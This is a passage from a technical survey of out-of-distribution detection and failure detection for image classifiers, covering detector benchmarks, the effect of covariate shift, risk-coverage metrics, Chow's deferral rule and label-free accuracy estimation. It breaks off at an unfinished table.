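MSP had an AUROC of 0.869 for separating correctly classified images from new classes, and 0.547 for separating misclassified images from new classes. The maximum logit had 0.863 and 0.618. At an accuracy of 76%, roughly that of a standard ResNet-50, the weighted averages are 0.792 for MSP and 0.804 for the maximum logit. The maximum logit has the higher average only because it rates misclassified images as more familiar. This counts as better OOD detection, since those images do come from the training distribution, but it also means that the maximum logit accepts more wrong answers. Its AUROC for separating correctly classified from misclassified ImageNet images was 0.777, compared with 0.864 for MSP.

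### How appearance changes the scores

A detector that responds to new classes should give a photograph of an unknown object a higher anomaly score than a sketch of a known one. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested this by comparing ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of new classes, with ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of the 1,000 known classes. All nine detectors had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning that they usually gave the sketch the higher score. The AUROC was 0.464 for MSP, 0.318 for ViM and 0.263 for nearest neighbours. The results were similar for ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in forms such as paintings, toys and embroidery.

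To test whether artworks were easier to detect simply because they were further from the training images than the new classes were, the researchers compared groups of images at similar distances. They measured each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet image, using features from a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. Energy, ViM and ReAct still detected ImageNet-R more easily than the new classes. For MSP, the difference was not statistically significant.

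In another of their examples, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an ostrich correctly with almost 100% confidence, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all rated it as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD. When the researchers zoomed in on the ostrich, the network still classified it correctly, with 98% confidence, and MSP rated it as more familiar than 95.3% of the new-class images. But the figure dropped to 83.7% for energy, 61.6% for ViM and 61.4% for ReAct. If the threshold were set to reject three quarters of the new-class images, ViM and ReAct would also reject the zoomed-in ostrich, even though the network classified it correctly.

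Another test ran the detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so every image should count as OOD, and a detector should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on any comparison. The detectors scored about 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD, but they rated heavily blurred images as less familiar than ordinary ones, and noisy images and artworks as more familiar. Simple properties of an image can therefore change these scores before the network has learned anything. The experiment doesn't show how large this effect is after training, when the network's features are quite different.

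In a working system, a detector with a fixed threshold can reject images that the model classifies correctly. The next table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that each detector rejects when its threshold is set to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD.

| Score | Ordinary ImageNet | Corrupted images | Artworks and other renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0 | 53.6 | 41.9 |
| Maximum logit | 17.8 | 65.6 | 58.7 |
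| Energy | 19.3 | 67.4 | 61.2 |
| ReAct | 27.1 | 73.5 | 68.0 |
| ViM | 22.2 | 85.3 | 68.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0 | 91.7 | 80.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 57.8 | 92.3 | 83.1 |

On ordinary images, ViM discards only slightly more correct answers than MSP. But on corrupted images, both methods discard more than half of the network's correct answers. ViM discards 853 of every 1,000, and MSP discards 536.

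These networks and detectors are several years old, but more recent work has found the same weakness. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports average AUROCs under covariate shift across five collections of new classes. MSP had 0.617 and ViM 0.210, so ViM usually ranked the images the wrong way round. ODIN, which is older than ViM, had 0.865, so the weakness varies between scores. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a test in which the known classes appear only in altered forms, such as sketches, while the new classes are ordinary ImageNet photographs. Earlier detectors had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.69. The paper's own method, which is based on whether the parts of an object fit together and depends less on appearance, had 0.80.

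### Familiar features and misplaced confidence

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its known classes, so better formulas will not solve the problem of out-of-distribution detection. In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When the researchers showed it dogs, its features for them almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and a Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 0.537.

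To estimate how well any feature-based detector could do, the researchers trained a linear classifier on features from both ImageNet and a collection of OOD images, then tested it on held-out images. Even with this advantage, which no real detector has, the classifier could not fully separate the harder collections from ImageNet. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong because a non-linear classifier might separate the features better, although no detector can separate identical features.

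Even when the features contain the necessary information, a detector may not find it. Most directions in the feature space don't help to identify a given set of new classes, but they still affect the distances a detector measures. The researchers kept only the 32 to 256 most informative directions, and chose the number using the OOD images themselves. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by over 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions varied between OOD datasets. In one vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. Without examples of the inputs a deployed model will meet, a developer can't know which directions to keep.

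Confidence-based scores have a different weakness, because a model can be unsure about a familiar image. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects. The networks were less certain about these photographs, and confidence-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Flagging such a photograph is a false alarm in OOD detection, but it may be justified in failure detection, because the model could easily name an object other than the one in the official label.

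A model can also be confident about a kind of input that was absent from its training data. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks, with the same confidence it had for real trucks. Larger networks trained on ImageNet were so confident about pictures of stripes that confidence-based detectors performed at about chance. Across 14 networks and three OOD collections, maximum softmax probability (MSP) accepted 66.5% of the OOD images at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

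The paper reports a similar result for text, though it is less clear that the model was failing. The language model BART had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same kind of threshold, confidence-based detectors accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions, so the detectors could not distinguish these pairs from familiar ones. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so many of BART's answers may have been right. Accepting those answers would have helped the user, even though it counts as a failure of OOD detection.

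### What larger models and outlier training change

Larger models reduce these problems but don't remove them. At the 95% threshold, MSP accepted 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a much larger vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data. For the maximum logit, the share fell from 80.4% to 44.8%. A model that has seen more kinds of images learns more of the features that distinguish them. But a linear classifier trained on both familiar and OOD features from the large model still had an AUROC below 0.95, and the best ordinary detector did worse. Using knowledge of the OOD images to choose the most informative directions closed much of this gap, so irrelevant features remain a problem at this scale.

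Some of the gains from scale may also come from the test itself. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compares 54 models and finds that more accurate classifiers were generally better at detecting new classes, with a sharp jump for models pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. But the test set, ImageNet-OOD, is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so those models had already seen its supposedly new classes. Their improvement is useful if a developer can pre-train on the kinds of input that will turn up later, but it doesn't show that the models detect unfamiliar inputs in general.

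Outlier exposure can make a network less accurate. In the earlier comparison of two CIFAR-10 networks, it lowered accuracy under covariate shift by over 10%. The shifted test images were pictures of the same classes from two other collections, and CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, blur and noise. Outlier exposure also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

*The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for such losses, which it calls the "sensitive-robust dilemma". Training a model to be unsure about new classes also makes it unsure about altered images of known classes if the two are not very different. The paper proves that, for detectors based on MSP, detecting new classes then conflicts with generalising under covariate shift. A developer who looks only at new-class AUROC would miss the poorer generalisation. In the earlier example of the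 new scanner, outlier exposure might improve detection of images of the wrong organ but make the model misread more valid scans.

### Red ink and black ink

Detectors can also miss a change because of what the model has learned to look at. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors on seven benchmarks of chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of industrial parts. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

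In the main experiment, networks learned to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign from images without ink or other marks. The researchers then tested whether detectors would flag images with ink on the skin. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.770 for red ink and 0.636 for green, purple and black ink together. Its AUROC for red ink was 31.5% higher than for black ink alone. We might expect the opposite, since red ink looks more like the mostly reddish-brown lesions in the training data.

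The red-ink result is less secure than it looks, because only 22 images had red ink alone, compared with 1,481 for purple and 839 for black. The researchers also chose the best settings for each type of mark after seeing the results. With features from some layers of the network, the effect disappeared. Two further experiments provide better evidence that colour and brightness matter:

- The researchers digitally changed the colour of charts that appear beside some lesions. When they turned red, orange and yellow charts black, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.938.
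- They added small squares to chest X-rays. For networks trained to detect enlarged hearts, which appear bright, the AUROC fell by an average of 6.31% as the squares went from bright to dark. After training on X-rays with artificially darkened hearts, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones.

The X-ray experiment is more informative because the squares stayed the same while the heart's appearance changed. It shows that detection depends partly on what the classifier was trained to examine.

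This probably happens because the Mahalanobis score gives little weight to deviations in directions where familiar images already vary a lot. Anthony and colleagues found that the directions most sensitive to the colour of a mark tended to have high variance, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap between colours for several detectors, but not all. Varying the colours of the training images had inconsistent effects, and the stronger version lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

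Across the real skin images, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points from similar to dissimilar colours for feature-based detectors and by 1.5 points for confidence-based ones. But a smaller fall does not mean better detection. MSP had an AUROC of 0.698 for red ink and 0.687 for the other colours, so it was steadier than Mahalanobis but worse at detecting red ink.

Classification accuracy was also lower on images with the ink colours that were harder to detect. It was 20 points lower with purple ink than on ordinary images, and 9 points lower with black ink. Across colours, the loss of accuracy was only weakly correlated with how well Mahalanobis detected the ink (r = 0.39). The inked images may differ in other ways, so the ink may not have caused the whole loss. But the people running this system would have had trouble using the unfamiliarity score to find the images on which the classifier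 was least reliable.

### Which shifted inputs should the model answer?

In these experiments, some outcomes count as errors only because of an earlier decision about how to treat covariate shift. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) reports that some researchers treat all altered images of known classes as in-distribution and others treat them all as OOD, while more recent work decides case by case, for example by whether the model classifies the image correctly.

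*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that models should generalise to covariate shift, such as altered images of known classes, and that detectors should flag only semantic shift. Machine learning aims to perform well beyond the training data, so a test that rewards detectors for rejecting those altered images works against that aim. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, takes the same view in its full-spectrum test, on the grounds that a blurry dog is still a dog. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) gives the example of a driving system trained in sunny weather, which should recognise a car in snow but reject a deer if it was never trained on deer.

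Developers design networks and vary the training images so that predictions stay the same when an object moves or the lighting changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* points out that using those predictions to detect covariate shift conflicts with this goal, because a well-built model would give the detector no signal.

Anthony and colleagues reply that some covariate shifts make the task unanswerable. A mark on a medical image can hide or distort the evidence for a diagnosis, even though the possible diagnoses are the same. Guille-Escuret and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a classifier must choose one label for a picture of a dog beside a cat. Both animals are known classes, but neither label is correct. Such a mistake could be serious if a system for detecting dangerous objects labelled a picture of a knife and a hat as "hat". In their survey,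 Yang and colleagues add that some models are never meant to transfer. For instance, an agent trained to play one game should refuse to act in a different environment.

We can test both positions on the skin classifier. Suppose it receives 300 images with ink, half of them malignant and half benign within each of these groups:

- In 100 images the ink is beside the lesion, and the model is right about 90.
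- In 100 the ink crosses part of the lesion, and the model is right about 70.
- In 100 the ink hides the lesion completely. The model has to guess, and is right about 50.

| Rule | Right answers kept | Wrong answers let through |
|---|---|---|
| Flag only new classes | 210 | 90 |
| Reject every image with ink | 0 | 0 |
| Reject images with a hidden lesion | 160 | 40 |

When the ink is beside the lesion, the case for generalisation is convincing. The evidence for the diagnosis is fully visible, rejecting the images would discard 90 right answers to avoid 10 wrong ones, and better training could reduce the errors further. When the ink hides the lesion, better training can't help, because the information is missing. Someone who wants models to generalise to every covariate shift could reply that hiding the lesion is no longer a covariate shift, since the image doesn't support either label. But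 somebody must then decide which images still support a label, and Guérin and colleagues note that this is hard for a heavily corrupted image.

A perfect failure detector would keep the 50 correct guesses, because it rejects only wrong answers. Anthony and colleagues would discard them, because an answer that is right by coincidence is not trustworthy. This disagreement makes little difference in practice. Because the lesions are hidden, a real detector cannot tell which guesses are right, so the best it can do is give each a 50% chance of being right. Any threshold above 50% then rejects all 100.

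The remaining disagreement is about the partly covered lesions. Whether to accept 70 right answers along with 30 wrong ones depends on how harmful a mistake would be and whether a doctor is available to look at the rejected images. It also depends on the model, since one trained on inked images might get 85 right. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) takes a middle position, arguing that classifiers would ideally be robust to covariate shift, but since their performance does fall, we also want to detect it.

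Some inputs are worth flagging even when the model answers correctly. A website may need to identify synthetic images that its classifier labels correctly, and a security team may want to know about failed attempts to fool a model. Guille-Escuret and colleagues therefore scored detectors on deliberately altered images in two ways, once for finding any alteration and once for finding only those that turned a right answer into a wrong one.

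For a system whose main risk is wrong answers, neither accepting every input from a known class nor rejecting every input from an unfamiliar source is adequate. The mammograms that Blum and colleagues studied contain no new classes, so a perfect detector under the full-spectrum definition would have accepted all 12 cancers that the system missed on the Philips device. Rejecting every image from that device would have caught those 12, but it would also have rejected the 21 cancers that the system found. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine images and text, describes the field as gradually moving from detecting unseen classes to detecting misclassified inputs, whichever kind of shift causes the mistake.

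## Predicting whether the model is right on each input

A failure detector should accept an input whenever the model it serves answers correctly, even if the input is unfamiliar.

### A target that depends on the model

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, give each test image x a label z, where f(x) is the model's answer and y is the true class:

z = +1 (accept) if f(x) = y, and z = −1 (reject) if f(x) ≠ y

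Every image of a new class gets −1, because none of the model's possible answers is right. Under covariate shift, the criterion matches the blanket rule of rejecting every shifted image when the model misclassifies all of them, and the blanket rule of accepting every one when it misclassifies none.

Guérin and colleagues call the same target out-of-model-scope detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also adopts this target, and notes that even training data often contain inputs that the model gets wrong. This affects how developers should build detectors, because detectors usually learn what is normal from the training data. One of Guérin and colleagues' networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. They fitted a simple detector, which draws a box around the features of each class, with and without misclassified training images. Leaving these images out raised the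 share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, averaged over 54 tests, while 68% of the flags were correct either way.

For the same image, it may be right to accept one model's prediction and reject another's. Averly and Chao compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a CLIP model that has a similar image network but was trained on much more diverse data.

| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | CLIP accuracy |
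|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (newer photographs, collected like the originals) | 72.4% | 59.5% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| Artworks and other renditions | 36.2% | 60.6% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong) | 0.0% | 22.8% |

CLIP's accuracy on the renditions is 24.4 points higher than ResNet-50's, so a perfect detector must accept CLIP's answer and reject ResNet-50's on at least 24.4% of these images. On at least 12.9% of ImageNetV2, it must accept ResNet-50's answer and reject CLIP's. A detector that examines only the image can't do this, because it gives the same verdict on both models' answers.

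Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, object that this approach gives each model its own rejection criteria, which may vary widely even on the same data. They add that it needs a robust trained model, so it doesn't help when the main aim is to detect the shift itself. These are good reasons not to use it to find a faulty camera or scanner, where there may be no classifier. But if the aim is to catch a classifier's mistakes, the criteria have to vary, because different classifiers make different mistakes.

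### Risk and coverage

In selective classification, a model answers only the inputs on which its confidence is high enough and defers the others, for example to a doctor. Its coverage is the fraction of inputs it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those answers. The table below lists ten inputs in order of decreasing confidence. Each row gives the results if the model answers that input and every input above it. The last column counts each error as a loss of 10 and each deferral as a loss of 4.

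| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Right | 10% | 0% | 36 |
| 0.96 | Right | 20% | 0% | 32 |
| 0.93 | Right | 30% | 0% | 28 |
| 0.90 | Wrong | 40% | 25% | 34 |
| 0.85 | Right | 50% | 20% | 30 |
| 0.75 | Right | 60% | 16.7% | 26 |
| 0.65 | Right | 70% | 14.3% | 22 |
| 0.50 | Wrong | 80% | 25% | 28 |
| 0.45 | Right | 90% | 22.2% | 24 |
| 0.35 | Wrong | 100% | 30% | 30 |

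The average of the ten risks, 15.3%, is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), the measure that Jaeger and colleagues recommend. If the three wrong answers had had the lowest confidence, the AURC would have been 6.5%, the lowest value possible with three errors in ten answers. AURC therefore falls both when the model makes fewer errors and when its confidence ranks errors below correct answers more consistently. Papers usually multiply AURC by 1,000, so they would report 15.3% as 153.

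### When to defer

The best threshold depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right, and suppose that right answers cost nothing. The expected cost of answering is (1 − p) × c_error, and the cost of deferring is c_defer. The model should answer if

(1 − p) × c_error < c_defer, or equivalently p > 1 − c_defer / c_error

This is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. With the costs in the table, the threshold is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The model answers the first seven inputs at a total cost of 22, the lowest in the table. The rule minimises expected cost, so in a sample this small another row could have had a lower cost by chance. The threshold would rise to 0.8 if deferring cost only 2, and deferring would never be worthwhile if it cost as much as an error.

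The rule doesn't mention whether an input is familiar. Unfamiliarity matters only if it changes the probability that the model is right.

Chow's rule needs calibrated confidence, because it compares p with a fixed number. Suppose an overconfident model gave each input a confidence halfway between the value in the table and 1. The ranking and the AURC would stay the same, but the lowest confidence would be 0.675, so the model would answer all ten inputs and the cost would rise from 22 to 30.

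Scores such as energy and Mahalanobis distance are not probabilities, so a developer has to convert them to estimate how likely the model is to be right. Jaeger and colleagues did this with Platt scaling, which uses labelled examples to fit an S-shaped curve from the score to that probability. Several of the converted scores were about as well calibrated as softmax confidence.

A developer who had labelled examples of the inputs the model will meet could ignore the probabilities and choose the row with the lowest loss in a table like the one above. Under distribution shift, developers usually lack such labels, and a model calibrated on familiar data may no longer be calibrated. If answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right only half the time on the new inputs, each has an expected loss of 5, and the model should have deferred for a loss of 4.

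### Competence regions

Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, tested how well a threshold set on familiar data works in a new environment. They treat scores such as energy or the distance to the nearest neighbours as incompetence scores, for which a high value suggests that the model will do badly. With a threshold α, the competence region is the set of inputs the model may answer:

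X(α) = {x : s(x) ≤ α}

They call a score admissible if, under any mild covariate shift, accuracy inside the region falls steadily as α rises. This monotonicity criterion is weaker than calibration because the score doesn't have to show how accurate the model is. A stricter threshold only has to raise accuracy inside the region.

The researchers used six image collections, each divided into four to ten domains. One of them, PACS, shows the same classes in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. In each of 32 tasks, they trained on all but one of a collection's domains and tested on the remaining one. They trained nine classifiers per task, six using methods meant to improve robustness and three using ordinary training with different architectures. They tested nine scores on each of the 288 resulting networks, which made 2,592 experiments. In every experiment, they set the threshold to accept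 95% of held-out images from the training domains.

On the curves they examined closely, accuracy fell as the threshold loosened. For example, a classifier trained without cartoons correctly classified all nine of the low-scoring cartoons they displayed, but only two of the nine high-scoring ones.

The table gives median results for two of the scores. "Gain" is the increase in accuracy, in percentage points, when the model answers only inside the competence region. "Gap" compares accuracy inside the region with the model's accuracy on familiar images, so zero means the two are equal.

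| Collection | Nearest neighbours: gain | Gap | Coverage | MSP: gain | Gap | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 11 | 0 | 66% | 7 | −4 | 84% |
| OfficeHome | 8 | −13 | 82% | 8 | −12 | 84% |
| VLCS | 2 | −9 | 87% | 2 | −10 | 93% |
| TerraIncognita | 32 | −8 | 37% | 4 | −38 | 85% |
| DomainNet | 4 | −6 | 85% | 3 | −8 | 94% |
| SVIRO | 4 | 0 | 28% | 4 | 0 | 60% |

The nearest-neighbour score restored accuracy on PACS, and both scores restored it on SVIRO, a dataset of car interiors. But on SVIRO the nearest-neighbour score accepted only 28% of the images, while MSP accepted 60% for the same gain in accuracy. On TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs from different camera sites, MSP accepted 85% of the images from the new site but left accuracy 38 points below its level on familiar data. The nearest-neighbour score removed most of that gap but accepted little more than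 a third of the images.

The gap varies widely around these medians. For nearest neighbours on TerraIncognita, its 90% interval runs from 36 points below accuracy on familiar data to 4 points above it. Inside the competence region, classifiers trained for robustness were not consistently more accurate than ordinary ones.

Müller and colleagues also added images of unknown classes, up to 25% of the test set. ViM's advantage grew as their share increased, while MSP and the maximum logit were less able to exclude them. A developer who expects new classes therefore has more reason to use a feature-based score.

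A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images prioritises coverage, so the researchers also tried one aimed at accuracy. They used familiar data to estimate the probability of error at each score, requiring that the estimate never fall as the score rose. The model then answered only if this estimate was no higher than its overall error rate on familiar images. Accuracy usually reached the familiar level with ViM, but coverage was low. The maximum logit gave higher coverage, but accuracy often fell short, as on TerraIncognita. The method assumes that a given score implies the same risk of error in the new environment. Müller and colleagues call it tentative because this assumption sometimes fails.

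### The softmax baseline

In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from several fields that all aimed to catch errors but had rarely been tested against one another. Their benchmark used tissue slides, wildlife photographs and standard image collections. It covered familiar images, corrupted ones, new classes, and new subclasses of known classes, such as an unfamiliar breed of ape. None of the published methods beat softmax-based confidence scores across the whole range.

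The next table gives AURC (× 1,000, lower is better) for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| New subclasses | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |

Mahalanobis was best on new classes, the task researchers had promoted it for, but its AURC on new subclasses was more than twice that of MSP. The benchmark also included ConfidNet, an extra network trained to predict how much probability the classifier gives to the true class. On wildlife photographs from familiar sites, ConfidNet's AURC was 143, compared with 62.3 for MSP.

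MSP probably looked worse in some earlier work because of rounding. Computers usually store confidence scores with 32 bits, which can round very high scores to exactly 1 and erase the order of the most confident answers. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, MSP's failure AUROC was 0.859 with 32 bits and 0.949 with 64.

Averly and Chao also found MSP best at separating right answers from wrong ones, both on familiar images and generally under covariate shift. Yang and colleagues reached a similar result with ImageNet-OOD. In Averly and Chao's experiments, models with higher accuracy on shifted images were generally better at separating their right answers from their errors. Higher accuracy on familiar images usually helped too, but not always. A ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe was more accurate than many other models, but its errors were harder to detect.

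### Training a classifier to reveal its errors

Recent methods keep MSP as the score but change the classifier's training to make it work better. *TrustLoRA* addresses a conflict in training between rejecting new classes and detecting misclassified corrupted images. Outlier exposure helps with the first, but the paper finds that it makes the second harder. According to the paper, the two tasks also have different ideal scores. For errors on known classes, it is the probability of the most likely class, as in Chow's rule. For new classes, it is the ratio of the density of familiar inputs to that of OOD inputs.

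The method freezes a trained classifier and adds two small sets of adjustable weights, called low-rank adapters. It trains one adapter with AugMix, which alters each image in several ways and penalises the model if its predictions for the different versions disagree. It trains the other with outlier exposure. Finally, it adds the two sets of changes together:

change = (1 − α) × AugMix change + α × outlier change

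A developer can adjust α without further training, and the experiments set it to 0.5. For a ResNet-18, the trained adapters contain about 0.25 million parameters, compared with 10.9 million in the original network.

The tests combined 15 kinds of corruption with six collections of new classes, using equal numbers of misclassified corrupted images and new-class images. The table gives AURC × 1,000 at the first and third severity levels. OpenMix is an earlier method that trains a classifier on blends of familiar images and outliers.

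| Method | CIFAR-10, level 1 | CIFAR-10, level 3 | CIFAR-100, level 1 | CIFAR-100, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.0 | 122.8 | 163.7 | 279.1 |
| Outlier-exposure adapter alone | 43.6 | 101.0 | 147.4 | 259.4 |
| AugMix adapter alone | 36.6 | 67.8 | 141.2 | 177.7 |
| OpenMix | 29.5 | 66.9 | 134.2 | 203.9 |
| TrustLoRA | 28.7 | 56.6 | 129.6 | 172.4 |

TrustLoRA had the lowest AURC in every column, but on CIFAR-100 at level 3 most of the improvement came from AugMix alone. AugMix is designed to make classifiers more accurate on altered images, so part of the improvement probably came from fewer errors rather than better detection. Detection also improved. At a threshold that accepted 95% of correct answers, TrustLoRA accepted 53.3% of the failures in this test, compared with 67.1% after ordinary training.

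The evidence for separate adapters is weaker. The paper concludes that they beat training the whole network on both objectives together, but on CIFAR-100 their AURC was lower only at level 1 (129.6 against 138.9) and was higher at level 2 (149.1 against 142.7).

*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* deals with models that combine several kinds of input, such as video frames and optical flow, which records movement between frames. The model makes one prediction from each input and a fused prediction from both. The paper finds that when the fused prediction is wrong, its confidence is more often lower than that of at least one single-input prediction. Training therefore includes the penalty

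L = ½ [max(0, c₁ − c) + max(0, c₂ − c)]

where c is the fused confidence and c₁ and c₂ are the single-input confidences. If the video prediction has a confidence of 0.8, the flow prediction 0.5 and the fused prediction 0.6, the penalty is ½ × (0.2 + 0) = 0.1.

This could backfire, because the model can reduce the penalty by becoming more confident in a wrong fused answer. The paper argues that the model also learns to lower the confidence of the unreliable single-input prediction. A second technique creates artificial failures by swapping 32 to 256 features from one input with features from the other. The more features it swaps, the more of the training label it moves from the true class to an extra outlier class. With 128 swapped features, each class gets half of the label.

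The table compares the full method with ordinary training on four human action video datasets. Both use MSP as the score. "Errors accepted" is the share of wrong answers that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of right answers.

| Collection | AURC, ordinary | AURC, new method | Errors accepted, ordinary | Errors accepted, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 29.6 | 20.0 | 52.1% | 42.0% |
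| EPIC-Kitchens | 115.0 | 103.3 | 76.8% | 71.6% |
| HAC | 42.9 | 27.4 | 66.7% | 39.4% |
| Kinetics-600 | 46.3 | 41.9 | 61.3% | 55.9% |

On HMDB51, the penalty alone reduced AURC to 24.5 and feature swapping alone reduced it to 25.1, so both contributed. These tests used familiar kinds of video. The researchers also corrupted the HAC video frames with severe blur, frost, brightness changes, pixelation or compression, while leaving the optical flow intact. The method still had a lower AURC than the alternatives in most cases, but a fault that damaged both the frames and the optical flow might be harder to detect.

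### Why covariate shift makes errors harder to find

On clear, familiar images, a classifier is usually more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Corruption removes evidence for the true class, so the model may be unsure even when it is right. Corruption may also make an object look like another class, and the model can then be confident but wrong. In the TrustLoRA experiments, the confidence values of right and wrong answers overlapped more as corruption increased. For the ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier, the AUROC for separating right answers from failures of both kinds fell from 0.830 at level 1 to 0.795 at level 2 and 0.767 at level 3.

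Real cameras cause the same difficulty. For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, researchers took about 202,000 photographs of 2,000 images displayed on a screen, varying the lighting and camera settings. The paper compares average detector scores with accuracy across 54 of these settings. MSP generally scored images as more familiar in settings where the classifier was more accurate. The relationship was weaker for ViM, which scored images as more familiar again as accuracy approached zero. ViM was nevertheless better than MSP at detecting new classes.

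A threshold that accepts 95% of right answers in a large labelled sample should accept about 95% of right answers on new inputs from the same distribution. Averly and Chao recommend this target over the usual one of accepting 95% of all familiar images. Because right answers tend to have higher confidence than errors, the threshold can be stricter, and all five detectors they tested then accepted fewer images of new classes. The developer can also use the labelled sample to choose a threshold that keeps risk below a limit, but that limit applies only while the distribution stays the same.

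Risk can rise sharply under shift even if the detector separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before. In the following example, the model gives answers for 1,000 familiar images and then 1,000 shifted ones, using the same threshold for both.

| Images | Right, wrong | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900, 100 | 855 (95%) | 40 (40%) | 89.5% | 4.5% |
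| Shifted, detector as good as before | 600, 400 | 570 (95%) | 160 (40%) | 73% | 21.9% |
| Shifted, detector worse | 600, 400 | 450 (75%) | 200 (50%) | 65% | 30.8% |

In the second row, the detector accepts the same proportions of right and wrong answers as before, but risk is almost five times as high because the model makes four times as many errors. In the third row, the detector also performs worse, and nearly a third of the accepted answers are wrong.

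Operators can see coverage fall without any labels, but they can't infer the risk from that fall. In the experiments by Müller and colleagues, median coverage with the nearest-neighbour score fell to 37% on TerraIncognita and 28% on SVIRO. Accuracy on the accepted images typically remained 8 points below its level on familiar data for TerraIncognita, but recovered completely for SVIRO.

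## Estimating accuracy on a batch of unlabelled inputs

An operator may care less about any single answer than about how often the model is right overall. To estimate this, the operator has the model, a validation set (labelled familiar inputs that the model did not train on) and a batch of new inputs without labels. An estimate for the batch doesn't show which answers are wrong, but it can help a hospital decide whether to use a model on its own scans. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, want such an estimate to trigger retraining, because unnecessary updates cost money and can introduce new errors. (Raising alarms as batches keep arriving is a separate problem.)

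### Estimates from the model's confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence, the mean of its maximum softmax probabilities over the batch. This estimate is right only if the model is calibrated on the new inputs, and networks tend to be overconfident under distribution shift.

Difference of confidences (DoC) corrects for the overconfidence that the model shows on familiar data:

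estimate = validation accuracy − (average validation confidence − average confidence on the new inputs)

Suppose a model has 80% accuracy and 88% average confidence on validation inputs, and 79% average confidence on new ones. Its confidence has fallen by 9 points, so difference of confidences (DoC) estimates its accuracy on the new inputs as 80 − 9 = 71%. This assumes that the model is still overconfident by 8 points, as it was on the validation inputs.

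Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, counts inputs instead of averaging their confidence:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on the validation set, here 80%.
2. Find the confidence threshold that 80% of the validation inputs exceed.
3. Find the share of new inputs that exceed the same threshold. If it is 65%, the estimated accuracy is 65%.

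The estimate depends only on the order of the confidence values. If every confidence value moved halfway to 1, the threshold would move too and the estimate would still be 65%. Negative entropy can replace maximum softmax probability as the measure of confidence.

The three methods have now given 79%, 71% and 65% for the same batch, and nothing in the batch shows which is closest.

ATC does not assume that every answer above the threshold is right. Some confident answers are wrong and some hesitant ones are right, and on the validation set these two groups are the same size because of how the developer chose the threshold. On any batch,

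ATC estimate − true accuracy = share of confident errors − share of hesitant right answers

ATC is therefore accurate if the two shares also balance on the new inputs. The next table shows one batch where they balance and one where they don't, with 1,000 inputs in each row.

| Inputs | Confident, right | Confident, wrong | Hesitant, right | Hesitant, wrong | ATC estimate | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
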